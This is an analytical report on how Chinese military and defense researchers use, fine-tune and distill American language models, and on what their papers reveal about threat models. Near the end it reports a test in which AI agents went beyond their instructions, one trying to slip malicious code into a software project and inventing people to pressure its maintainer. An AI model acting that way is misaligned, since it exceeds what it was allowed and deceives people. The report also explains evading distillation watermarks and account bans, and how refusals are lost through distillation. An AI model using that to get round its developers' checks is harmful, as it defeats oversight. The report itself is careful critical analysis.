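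The researchers' claim to have beaten Vicuna is also weak. According to Cheung, they used BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by how many words or phrases it shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "the missile has a range of 300 kilometers" and the model writes "900 kilometers" instead, seven of the eight words match, for a simple overlap score of 88%, although the answer is dangerously wrong. Fine-tuning on military dialogues would also train ChatBIT to phrase its answers like a military reference, which would raise its score even if its answers were no more accurate than Vicuna's.

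In the researchers' examples, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory while Vicuna got it wrong, and ChatBIT explained a Chinese measure of combat effectiveness in more depth. Because the researchers chose these two examples themselves, they show little about the average answer.

Cheung says ChatBIT "appears to be a powerful model" and reports that its developers consider it ready for use. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its capabilities, and the ChatBIT paper doesn't say whether anyone has put it into service. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, notes that the same paper warns that current language models invent too much to be used directly in open-source intelligence. ChatBIT is good evidence that PLA researchers could obtain and fine-tune Llama, but there is little evidence that the resulting model worked well.

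A team at AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, also used Llama 2 to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Cheung reports that this raised the reward score by about 25–31% in a simulation, but that doesn't show how the system would perform against a real radar. Researchers at the Chinese arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

### Meta's rules and its exceptions

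Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and Meta's license makes the policy binding on users. Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorized and broke the policy. It also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but Pomfret and Pang point out that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms once a model is public.

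Meta's ban on military use of Llama 2 made no exception for the US Army. Yet TRACLM's second version used Llama 2, and the paper describing it came out in October 2024, before Meta publicly allowed such work. Scale AI had also been working on Defense Llama before Meta allowed it publicly, although the Llama 3 policy contained the same ban. Meta may have given permission privately in both cases.

On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that US defense and national security users could use its models. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, listed Scale AI among the partners and said their work included planning operations, finding adversaries' weaknesses and speeding up aircraft repairs. These partnerships must have been under way before the story appeared, so ChatBIT is unlikely to have caused the change. Clegg argued that China and other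 rivals were racing to build their own open models, and that the world would be better off with American ones as the standard.

Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the European Union's institutions, as Kaplan announced.

Meta's general ban on military use stayed in place. A copy of the Llama 4 terms in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licenses, still forbids military use and removal of the model's safety measures. Deccan Herald called the American permission an exception to the policy. Meta's rules now depend on who the user is, so a French officer may use Llama to plan an operation, but a PLA officer may not use it even to translate a manual.

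Meta's terms place some constraint on a contractor such as Scale AI, which wants to keep working with Meta and can be sued in an American court, but very little on China's Academy of Military Science.

### Why Aiwu's builders passed over Llama

Researchers at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, considered Llama but chose a Chinese model instead. *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to help commanders plan. Because military networks have no internet connection, the researchers tested the original Llama 7B and two small models from the Chinese GLM family on a small local machine with two graphics cards. They also tested three larger Chinese models online for comparison.

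Cui and colleagues' published comparison describes the six models in words rather than scores. It rates all six "usable" for picking out details such as people and places, and says they all wrote plans good enough for reference, though Llama's Chinese was weak. These ratings barely separate the models. The team chose GLM-6B because it handled Chinese well, ran on cheap hardware and came from a Chinese developer. They wanted a model under domestic control, and called the Llama family a typical example of models that were not.

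Model size also mattered. GLM-6B needs only about 7 gigabytes of memory when compressed to four bits per parameter. GLM-4, the strongest of the online models, has 130 billion parameters, so its weights alone would take up about 65 gigabytes at the same compression, and the two cards had 64 gigabytes in total. GLM-4 was also available only as a cloud service.

The online models also returned an error message about unsafe or sensitive content when researchers asked direct military questions. Chinese military researchers therefore ran into refusals from Chinese companies' services, much as Scale AI's users did with American models. Cui and colleagues say the errors came from the services' programming interface, so a local copy would avoid them.

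Unlike ChatBIT's developers, Cui and colleagues relied mainly on prompts and outside documents instead of retraining the model. The system splits documents into passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to the commander's question, and adds them to the prompt. An army can update the system by replacing a document, without retraining the model. Separate programs handle tasks that language models do badly, such as planning routes. The researchers left further training on military language for later.

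Cui and colleagues report only one test in detail, an earthquake rescue. A commander gave the task by voice to a virtual staff officer, also named Aiwu. The model picked out the key details for a person to confirm, other programs found nearby rescue forces and routes, and the model drafted a plan for getting the forces there. Cui and colleagues say that performance basically met expectations, but they give no success rate and admit that their training data was limited in size and quality.

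Cheung's article on Llama says that Aiwu can carry out diverse missions under challenging conditions, on crewed and uncrewed platforms. The researchers' own account supports much less, reporting one relief exercise and describing links to uncrewed platforms as an extension of the system. The article also doesn't mention that the researchers had tested Llama and chosen something else.

### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

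Aiwu's developers chose Llama before DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, which made it much easier to do without Llama. By late May 2025, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records from the PLA and China's defense industry, the earliest from February. There were far fewer references to Alibaba's Qwen or to ChatGLM, a name used for the GLM models. The DeepSeek count includes repeated references to the same documents, so the number of purchases is lower, and a purchase request doesn't show that the model was used.

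A NORINCO research institute applied in October 2024 for a patent on an intelligence model built on ChatGLM, and received it in May 2025. DataExa, a defense contractor, applied for a patent on fine-tuning a military model based on Qwen. Another contractor, TRS, says it has supplied an intelligence model built on DeepSeek to customers including two PLA universities. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

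Chinese military researchers were still considering Llama at the end of 2024. In October, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent on processing satellite images, and the application repeatedly mentions Llama 2. In December, Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, and colleagues applied for a patent on turning English websites into Chinese news briefs. Their application lists Llama alongside Qwen, ChatGLM and other models. Patent applications often list every model that might work, so the list doesn't show which one they used.

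DeepSeek's models may also refuse less often. R1 answered more of the American veterans' questions than any other public model in the EdgeRunner study, while the Qwen model refused almost two-thirds of them. The veterans' questions were in English, so a PLA officer asking in Chinese about Taiwan might get very different results. Nothing in the procurement records shows that the PLA chose DeepSeek for this reason. Its strength in Chinese and its domestic origin would be reason enough, and a PLA unit can use it without breaking Meta's rules.

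## Military models trained on the outputs of closed models

An army can't download a closed model, but it can train its own model on the closed model's answers. Chinese military researchers have published several papers on this kind of distillation. In the best-documented cases, the resulting models are tiny by current standards, and each does one narrow kind of task.

### How distillation works

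A civilian project at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana shows the whole process, and it also bears on the best-known military case. Su and McMillan (2023), in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, trained a small model to describe a piece of computer code in one sentence. They took four steps:

1. They queried the teacher. In June 2023 they sent GPT-3.5 about 2.15 million Java methods, short blocks of code that each do one job, and asked for a one-sentence description of each. The code came from open-source projects.
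2. They filtered the answers, dropping about 20,000 that were empty or not in English.
3. They trained the student, a model with 350 million parameters, on the remaining pairs of code and description. This took ten and a half hours on a workstation graphics card.
4. They tested the student on the same narrow task, using code that they had kept out of its training.

The right filter depends on the task. Two million descriptions were too many to check by hand, so Su and McMillan had programmers judge a sample of 450. The programmers preferred GPT-3.5's description to the human-written one 80% of the time. A program can do the checking when the questions have known answers. Otherwise, researchers can ask the teacher model the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree. Cheung reports that a team at Guizhou Minzu University did this with GPT-3.5.

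In the third step, the student reads a piece of code and tries to predict the teacher's description one word at a time. Its error on each word is:

error = −ln p(the teacher's next word)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher used. The error is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the total error over all the descriptions. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that a machine wrote the examples. A researcher who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's internal activity, but a customer of a closed model usually gets only text.

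Collecting the text is cheap. Another research team paid $1.50 per million tokens sent to a version of GPT-3.5 and $2 per million tokens received. At those prices, all of Notre Dame's queries would have cost about $600 if the average request was 150 tokens long and the average description 25.

Fifteen programmers compared the student model's descriptions with GPT-3.5's without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-3.5's 52% of the time and the student's 46%. With 450 comparisons, a gap that small could be due to chance. A second group judged 150 of the same pairs, and only 59% of its answers matched the first group's, so many of the choices must have been nearly random.

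The student model needed to be big enough to learn from so many examples. Increasing the number of examples from 170,000 to 2.15 million raised its score for similarity to GPT-3.5's descriptions from 40.7 to 44.8 out of 100, but lowered the score of a much smaller student (38 million parameters) from 33.9 to 32.1.

The student had already learned Java by training on 52 million Java methods, so GPT-3.5's outputs only taught it what a good description looks like. Su and McMillan warn against expecting more than that. They cite research in which small models trained to imitate all of ChatGPT's abilities did badly on requests unlike their training examples.

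### The paper from Unit 96941

Six members of PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing studied the same task in *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in a Chinese journal of command and control. They also used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and a student model with 350 million parameters. Their English abstract follows the Notre Dame paper's almost sentence by sentence.

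| Su and McMillan (Notre Dame) | You and colleagues (Unit 96941) |
|---|---|
| "programmers must send their code to untrusted third parties for processing" | "programmers must send their code to an untrusted third party for processing" |
| "not acceptable to many organizations" | "unacceptable to many organizations" |
| "an open source model using sample output generated by GPT-3.5" | "example output generated by GPT-3.5 to train an open source model" |
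| "a process related to knowledge distillation" | "a process related to knowledge distillation" |

The overlap extends to at least one sentence of the Chinese text. Cheung quotes the unit's finding that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision. Su and McMillan reported the same result on all three.

The unit's abstract doesn't mention Notre Dame, but abstracts rarely name earlier work, and the full paper may well credit it. The overlap alone doesn't show whether the unit repeated the experiment, adapted it to other code, or mainly explained it to Chinese readers.

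The paper is weaker evidence that the unit extracted anything from OpenAI because Su and McMillan released their code, trained models and all of GPT-3.5's responses, so anyone can train the same student model without an OpenAI account. The unit's researchers write in their abstract that they used output generated by GPT-3.5, which would be true whether they collected it themselves or downloaded it from Notre Dame.

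In a story carried by Aaj News, Reuters reported that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code. The abstract doesn't mention military code, and its argument conflicts with that account. You and colleagues object to sending code to an outside company and offer the small model as a way to avoid it. In Notre Dame's version of the method, OpenAI receives only public code. An organization can then run the student model on private code on its own computer, because the model needs only one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

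Reuters may have relied on a passage in the body of the paper. But if the unit followed Notre Dame's method, it never sent its sensitive code to OpenAI.

The two accounts also disagree about the unit. Cheung suggests that it may belong to the Rocket Force, while Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber unit. This affects how the tool might be used, since a missile unit might want to document its own old software, whereas a cyber unit might want to understand someone else's software.

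Either way, the gain in capability was small. A model that describes code in one sentence saves a programmer some reading, but it doesn't find security holes or write new code. By the time the paper came out, the unit could also have downloaded a DeepSeek or Qwen model and used it to summarize code on a closed network, without any distillation. The paper is decent evidence that officers in a numbered unit were interested in getting the benefits of ChatGPT without trusting OpenAI with their code, which is also what Notre Dame wanted for American companies.

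### Copying the reasoning

A more ambitious form of distillation trains a model to copy the steps another model takes to reach an answer, known as its chain of thought. Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) tried this with a version of GPT-3.5 in *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*. Four of the five authors were at Xidian University in Xi'an. The fifth was a master's student at a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police engineering university, which built the Aiwu planning system.

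Their main improvement was to the way they questioned the teacher model, GPT-3.5. It first answered every question and wrote out its steps. A program then grouped the questions by meaning and, from each group, picked a typical question that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions again with these worked examples in the prompt. On a set of addition and subtraction problems, the full method raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 91.1%. The researchers also halved their costs by skipping the second request for the final answer when the written steps already contained it.

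They then trained students with 60 million to 355 million parameters. The table compares the teacher with the best student on each test, all using the improved method.

| Test | Teacher (GPT-3.5) | Best student |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a single equation | 91.3% | 10.5% |
| Addition and subtraction | 91.1% | 14.3% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 98.1% | 19.4% |
| Varied arithmetic word problems | 79.3% | 14.0% |
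| Joining the last letters of four names | 82.0% | 70.0% |
| Working out a date | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| Following three shuffled objects | 63.0% | 75.1% |
| Following a flipped coin | 100% | 100% |

The students did well on puzzles with a fixed pattern and sometimes beat their teacher, GPT-3.5. They had an advantage because the training and test questions came from the same collections. For puzzles about shuffled objects, a student trained on 525 examples similar to the test questions, while GPT-3.5 saw only a few.

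GPT-3.5 scored at least 79% on all four arithmetic tests, while no student model reached 20% on any of them. The student models had been trained on thousands of correct solutions and could presumably write something that looked like one, but their answers were usually wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that even small models can acquire excellent logical reasoning through distillation, but the arithmetic scores are hard to reconcile with that.

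A larger student model can retain more of its training. *Research on automatic extraction of technical and function words extraction method*, a civilian study of patents, used ChatGPT's outputs to train the Chinese model ChatGLM3 to extract technical terms. The terms ChatGLM3 extracted were more often correct than ChatGPT's, but it missed more terms. Such a model could be useful to an analyst who wants a list with few errors, but a poor choice for one who must not miss anything.

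Cheung describes Li and colleagues' work as possibly illegitimate distillation, citing OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to develop competing models and its restrictions on national security uses. The cited usage policy dates from October 2025, after the study appeared in May 2024. The researchers' model also fails four out of five arithmetic problems, so it's hard to see how it competes with OpenAI. Cheung adds that the researchers manually corrected weaker outputs, but the method they describe selects examples with the right answer and doesn't rewrite the wrong ones.

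All eight tests are public, and none has military content. The experiment gave the police a model that can keep track of a coin. The police laboratory's interest in military uses is clearer from another paper that the same master's student co-wrote a few months later. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covers the military tasks that large models might do and the abilities they would need. Distillation would be an obvious way to fit such abilities onto small computers in the field.

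### A classifier trained with Claude

Researchers at the North University of China, a civilian university with roots in the weapons industry, trained a text classifier on data from Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest Claude 3 model. According to Cheung, they propose using it for social media monitoring and content moderation. Cheung's notes are mixed up here too, and the footnote for this claim cites the paper on prompt injection in command systems. The title that fits is from a paper by Yin Zhaoyu and colleagues on classifying text with few labeled examples and limited hardware.

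A classifier needs examples of each category, and people are slow and expensive at writing or labeling them. A language model can produce thousands in an afternoon. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin et al., 2026) studies this use of large models for languages with little labeled text. As its title suggests, a large model may be more valuable for writing the training examples than for classifying posts itself. A small classifier trained on those examples is also far cheaper to run, which matters a lot to anyone monitoring millions of posts.

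A classifier for monitoring social media can be used to remove spam or to find dissidents, depending on its categories. That makes this case more troubling than the code summarizer, even though the university isn't military. Claude's contribution was fairly ordinary, though. Many models, including open-weight Chinese ones, could have written the examples, so blocking access to Claude would have been at most an inconvenience.

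Other work from China's defense industry often appears alongside these papers, but it is less clear whether that work involves a closed American model. In *Targeted Distillation for Sentiment Analysis*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a compact model to detect opinions and emotions in text. Most of them work at the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, and one is at the 30th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense company. Their abstract describes the source models only as "advanced large language models", which could include open-weight ones.

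Cheung also says that the 30th Research Institute has used distillation to build tools for collecting intelligence, detecting malware and tracing cyberattacks. The paper cited for this has "survey" in its title, so it may review what language models can do for cyber defense rather than describe a working tool.

### Hiding the copying

Some developers could detect distillation through watermarks. To watermark text, a model's developer secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly favor words from one half. A reader won't notice, but someone who knows the secret can count the favored words. If n is the number of words and f the number of favored ones, the strength of the evidence is:

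z = (f − n/2) / √(n/4)

Text without a watermark should have a z-score near zero, and a score above about 4 is very unlikely to occur by chance. A 200-word answer with 140 favored words has a z-score of 5.7.

A student trained on watermarked text may pick up a faint version of the same preference. If it uses favored words 52% of the time, the preference is too weak to detect in 200 words, where z is about 0.6, but in 100,000 words z is above 12. The teacher's developer might therefore catch a suspected copy if it can question it at length. An obvious countermeasure is to have another model rephrase the teacher's answers before training on them, which changes the word choices but keeps most of the content.

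Cheung reports that researchers from the PLA's Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University have studied how to remove watermarks while keeping the teacher model's abilities. It is unclear whether this work would help hide the copying of a model such as Claude, because the matching title in Cheung's notes, a 2026 paper by Wang Wen and colleagues, concerns watermarks in "deep neural network models", a phrase that usually refers to a different kind of watermark.

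An owner can watermark a model itself, rather than its text, by training it to give odd responses to a few secret inputs. If a rival's product gives the same responses, the owner has evidence of theft. This kind of watermark is technically a harmless backdoor, and distillation tends to remove it because the student model never sees the secret inputs. Much of the research on such watermarks uses image classifiers, as Shi Jiale and colleagues' attack on a distilled copy probably does. If Wang Wen and colleagues' paper does too, it doesn't show that anyone in the PLA can remove a watermark from text written by ChatGPT or Claude.

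Cheung's clearest example of deliberate concealment also seems to be a misreading. Cheung presents a University of Science and Technology of China team's use of distillation for stealth as an effort to hide a model's origins. The paper's title describes a backdoor attack on federated learning, the joint training method in the South Korean paper on allies. Cheung explains in a footnote that distillation here weakens the unusual features that give away a tampered contribution. The attackers use it to hide a backdoor from the other participants, not to copy a closed model or disguise where one came from.

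The PLA also has reasons to prevent distillation. In January 2026, researchers at its Army Engineering University published a paper on defending models against it. A military model fine-tuned on secret documents could leak them to a disloyal user or an intruder who questioned it often enough. The defenses are the same ones American companies need, such as limiting the number of questions, watching for unusual patterns, and making the answers less useful as training data. As with almost any security research, knowing how these defenses work would also help someone trying to get around them.

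### Commercial campaigns

The largest reported distillation efforts came from companies. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all Chinese companies, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and software tool use.

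The 16 million requests averaged fewer than 700 per account. One reason to use so many accounts is that a single account making all the requests would be easy to spot. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

Comparing the number of exchanges can mislead because their lengths vary widely. DeepSeek and Moonshot accounted for roughly three million exchanges, not much more than the 2.15 million descriptions that two people at Notre Dame collected from GPT-3.5 in a month. But those descriptions averaged about 18 words, while an exchange in which Claude plans and writes a program can run to thousands of words. By comparison, Li and colleagues' eight sets had 3,235 training questions, so with eight answers to each, they would have trained on at most about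 26,000 responses.

DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. The student model writes its own answers, the teacher model scores them, and training pushes the student toward answers that score well. The student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording, and in principle it can become better than the teacher, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

Anthropic identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax from its own records, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to them. It also competes with all three. But OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep separate logs, so it seems unlikely that all of them are wrong. Searches found no reply from the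 three accused companies to Anthropic's figures, though they may have answered in Chinese or in private.

It is hard to tell whether the campaigns made much difference. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much a model gains from distillation, and that the gain probably depends on the ability being copied and the skill of the company copying it.

Cheung cites a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences that looked for traces in the models themselves, using jailbreaks to get Chinese models to output information about their origins. Responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The US Army's TRACLM also sometimes names OpenAI, because of its general training data. Text written by ChatGPT is common online, so a company can train on a good deal of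 it without using fraudulent accounts.

Safeguards don't reliably carry over through distillation. A student model learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and a company that wants useful answers has good reason to filter those out. The company can add its own safety training afterward, but distillation doesn't require it.

None of the three companies is a defense research institution, but the PLA and China's defense industry already buy systems built on DeepSeek. If DeepSeek was trained on Claude's outputs, a military unit gets some of the benefit by downloading a free model, and Anthropic has no account to ban. The armed forces would probably gain far more this way than from their own distillation papers.

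## What the papers show about states' threat models

Armed forces seldom publish their threat models, so outsiders try to infer them from papers, patents and purchase records. Many public claims about what China's military wants from American AI come from two reviews of such documents, one by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation and the other by Recorded Future.

### The Jamestown and Reuters review

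The Reuters story of July 2026 covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, of which Jamestown had analyzed more than 60. Cheung published Jamestown's account the same month. The two reports shared about three-quarters of the evidence, so they are not fully independent confirmation of the same finding.

Cheung describes a review of "dozens" of papers published from 2024 to 2026, but doesn't give the databases searched, the search terms, or the rule for including a paper. Without these, readers can't tell how typical the papers are. Sixty troubling papers on distillation would suggest a national effort if there were only 100 papers on the subject, but very little if there were 10,000.

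Readers can check only the papers cited in the notes. These include 15 Chinese works, among them an article on contract law and DeepSeek's own technical report. By the affiliations Cheung gives, five of the 15 have an author from the PLA or the People's Armed Police. Only two of those five clearly used the output of a closed American model: the paper on the code summarizer and the one on the student models that failed at arithmetic. Of the other three, one is a literature review on jailbreaks and two probably concern image classifiers. The notes also include two papers on backdoors in federated learning, which have little bearing on frontier models. The 45 or more papers missing from the notes could be stronger evidence, but a writer would normally cite the best examples.

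The three mismatched notes in Cheung's review are in the wrong order. Each description fits a real paper, so this looks like an editing mistake rather than invented evidence. But the authors' names are wrong in the text as well as in the notes, and anyone who looks up the most striking experiment in the review will find a paper about something else. For five other works, the year in the text differs from the year in the note.

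Cheung argues that because publication takes one to two years, the papers show the minimum China can do now. Chinese journals do have this delay, but it is shorter elsewhere. The TVChain jailbreak paper, for example, tested a model from April 2025 and appeared at an international conference within about a year. But a published result shows a minimum only if it is accurate, and only for the researchers who got it, since soldiers may never get to use a classifier that works in a journal article.

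Cheung also calls the papers "just the tip of the iceberg", because Chinese institutions have strong reasons to hide distillation. If so, researchers who name GPT-3.5 in their abstract probably thought they had nothing to hide, so their papers are a poor guide to the work that others conceal.

### Recorded Future's study

Haver studied how the PLA might use generative AI for intelligence work, a separate question from how it might attack American models. The study draws on articles in PLA media, papers by PLA personnel, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity, mostly from 2023 onward. Using several kinds of document helps because they have different weaknesses. For example, a professor's paper may propose something no commander wants, and a contractor may advertise a product that doesn't work.

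Haver also defines terms more carefully. Chinese documents often refer to a "large model", which may or may not generate text, and Haver counts a reference only when something else in the document shows that the model does. Haver warns that the sources don't necessarily represent PLA policy, and doesn't judge whether their technical claims are true.

Because of this caution, Haver found only three likely cases of a military or defense industry body buying or trying to buy generative AI for intelligence purposes, out of hundreds of likely references to the technology in procurement records. Another 15 cases were plausible but unconfirmed. One of the three likely cases was a system to watch the internet for signs of infectious disease, which a civilian health ministry might also want.

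Another was a tender in which a research institute of China's state shipbuilder asked for a tool that would work with an "OpenAI interface". Haver concludes that the institute was likely seeking OpenAI's technology. It may have been, but programmers also use the phrase for other companies' models, because many services, including DeepSeek's, accept requests in the format OpenAI designed.

The patents vary just as much in what they show. In September 2024, an institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on summarizing intelligence. The application names ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, along with Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which the inventors almost certainly hadn't used because Google DeepMind never released them to the public. A more specific application, from the academy's War Research Institute, discusses using GPT-3.5 Turbo's API to help fine-tune a model that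 turns online news into datasets of political and economic events.

Haver follows the US intelligence community's probability scale, on which "likely" can mean as little as 55%. Headlines tend to omit that qualification. Outsiders also can't check the procurement counts, because Haver says in the footnotes only that Recorded Future's research group holds the documents. The group may have good reasons for withholding them, such as protecting its access to Chinese websites. The study contains at least one small error, since its summary dates a patent application to December 2024 and its main text to October.

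In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul studied only procurement documents, thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found that the PLA was seeking AI for decision support, better sensors and combining data from many sources. A request for proposals is better evidence of intent than a paper, because an office that issues one expects to spend money. But it also shows what the buyer doesn't yet have, and the PLA would probably keep secret any request for a tool to attack Claude.

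### The two accounts of Unit 96941

The unit behind the code summarizer paper may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, as Cheung suggests, or may be an intelligence and cyber unit, as Reuters reported. The paper gives only the unit's number and a Beijing postcode.

Unit 96941's number supports Cheung's account. *中国におけるロケット軍建設* (The Building of China's Rocket Force), a 2025 study on the Japanese defense ministry's website, lists 33 unit numbers under three Rocket Force bases, all beginning with 96. Unit 96941 isn't on the list, but the list covers only those bases. Unit 96901, which has a similar number and is also in Beijing, works on missiles. One of its members co-wrote *Zero-range Orientation Closed-loop Guidance Method Based on Neural Network* (2024), a paper about steering solid-fuel vehicles.

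Until 2024, cyber units belonged to a different service, the Strategic Support Force. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Military Aerospace Force*, that service received unit numbers between 32001 and 32100 but seems to have used new numbers sparingly, so some of its units may have kept older ones.

Both descriptions could be right, since a missile force also needs people who collect intelligence and protect computers. Unit 96941 probably belongs to the Rocket Force, but we can't infer from that what it does there, and the evidence is far too weak to conclude that missile crews are using ChatGPT.

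### Four roles for a model

Papers on the same attack can reflect quite different worries, depending on who is using the model.

| Role of the model | What the state has in mind | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Target in an enemy's service | Making the enemy's AI fail, mislead or leak | Prompt injection, backdoors, poisoned data, altered images |
| Tool in an enemy's hands | Stopping AI from helping with hacking, propaganda or weapons | Testing models with jailbreaks |
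| Dependency of one's own forces | Keeping one's own AI reliable and loyal | Testing for errors and for all the attacks in the first row |
| Source of capability to copy | Getting a rival's abilities cheaply | Distillation |

The type of attack a paper studies is a useful clue to its threat model. A jailbreak helps the person typing the prompt, so it does not by itself harm an enemy who relies on the same model. NUDT's jailbreak papers are therefore more informative about how someone could misuse ChatGPT than about how the PLA would disrupt an American headquarters that used it.

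### A target in an enemy's service

The clearest Chinese evidence for this role comes from military training rather than papers on chatbots. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Defense One, 2025), Singer and Graham describe what the PLA calls "counter-AI warfare". Troops are learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed false data to an opponent's systems, and swamp battlefield computers with noise. Singer and Graham summarize the approach as attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. They report that the official newspaper PLA Daily argued in May 2025 that attacking all three at once was the most reliable method.

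The examples mostly involve sensors and the programs that interpret them, not language models. They fit the Chinese research on fooling image classifiers much better than they fit NUDT's jailbreaks. A language model becomes this kind of target once an enemy uses it to sort reports or photographs, as in Jiang Biyi and colleagues' paper on command systems.

Some American writers want to do the same to China. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from a research center at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data that adversaries use to train military AI. It proposes using the covert action rules in Title 50 of the US Code as the legal basis. This is a proposal, not government policy, but it is more explicit about attacking an enemy's AI than anything in the JailExpert or TVChain papers.

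The published American programs from DARPA and IARPA are more defensive. The South Korean, Swiss and Swedish work doesn't treat an enemy's model as a target, though this may reflect only what those countries choose to publish.

### A tool in an enemy's hands

American institutions pay more attention to how attackers could use the models. NNSA tested Claude to find out whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Defense News reported that hackers backed by China, Russia and other countries were already using Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot to create malware and fake personas. The planned Swiss study of cyberattacks on Swiss targets addresses a similar threat.

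It can be hard to tell who is using an AI tool. An anonymous military official told Defense News that China "appears" to be the most skilled at offensive AI, but warned that countries and criminals can use AI to pass for one another. The official doesn't speak Chinese but can now write programs in it with ChatGPT. Chinese comments in malware are therefore weaker evidence than before that a Chinese speaker wrote it.

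The PLA has a similar fear about its own analysts. In June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, PLA Daily warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use deepfakes to interfere with their rivals. According to Haver, researchers at the Academy of Military Science worried in 2023 that competitors would generate fake technical documents to mislead analysts who track foreign weapons research. These analysts depend on public sources, so a few hundred convincing fake papers about a new missile could waste a lot of their time.

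Chinese institutions have also considered using the tool themselves. In April 2024, a research institute of the arms maker NORINCO applied for a patent on using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for "cognitive warfare" (influencing how an enemy thinks and decides). OpenAI had announced Sora only two months earlier and didn't release it to the public until that December, so the inventors were probably describing a plan for a product they had seen only in demonstrations.

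One story in official military media doesn't fit any of the four roles. In August 2026, the PLA's news site reprinted an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency, under the headline *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Some American AI Models Found to Persist in Harmful Behavior in Tests). It described cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which AI agents went well outside their instructions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

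Here the danger came from the model itself, since nobody had told the agent to do this. The Chinese article is fairly balanced. It mentions that the testers had opened internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it includes both companies' objections. The reprint shows that editors thought the story would interest military readers, but it is weak evidence that the PLA plans for American AI escaping control.

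### A dependency of one's own forces

Chinese and American institutions resemble each other most as users of AI models. The Pentagon's medical exercise, DARPA's vehicle tests and IARPA's search for backdoors all concern whether American forces could trust a model they used. The South Korean paper is about whether a country could trust its allies with a shared model.

PLA writers are nearly as worried. An August 2024 article in PLA Daily argued that large models can't replace up-to-date intelligence, because they are limited to what was in their training data. The same year, researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems in command and control could have catastrophic consequences. Others at the academy pointed to data leaks, unexplainable answers and the difficulty of training a model on state secrets. Singer and Graham report that PLA leaders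 are also drilling their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong.

Some Chinese writers add a political concern largely absent from the American studies. Researchers at the police university in Beijing warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Haver sees the opposite danger, that a model trained to satisfy the Communist Party may give analysts answers that match what their superiors already believe, including their worst suspicions about foreign intentions.

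These worries naturally lead to a preference for domestic models, which is partly why Cui and colleagues decided against Llama for the Aiwu planning system. An American officer who avoided DeepSeek would be making much the same choice.

### A source of capability to copy

Distillation appears mostly in the Chinese papers, possibly because the strongest closed models are American and the Pentagon can usually buy access to them. American defense researchers have little need to distill a Chinese model when companies such as DeepSeek release theirs for free.

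The Chinese papers don't always treat copying as a military goal. In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe their method as a way to give small models strong reasoning at lower cost, and they mention no military use. Copying overlaps with dependency in the paper from Unit 96941, because You and colleagues copied GPT-3.5 partly to avoid relying on OpenAI.

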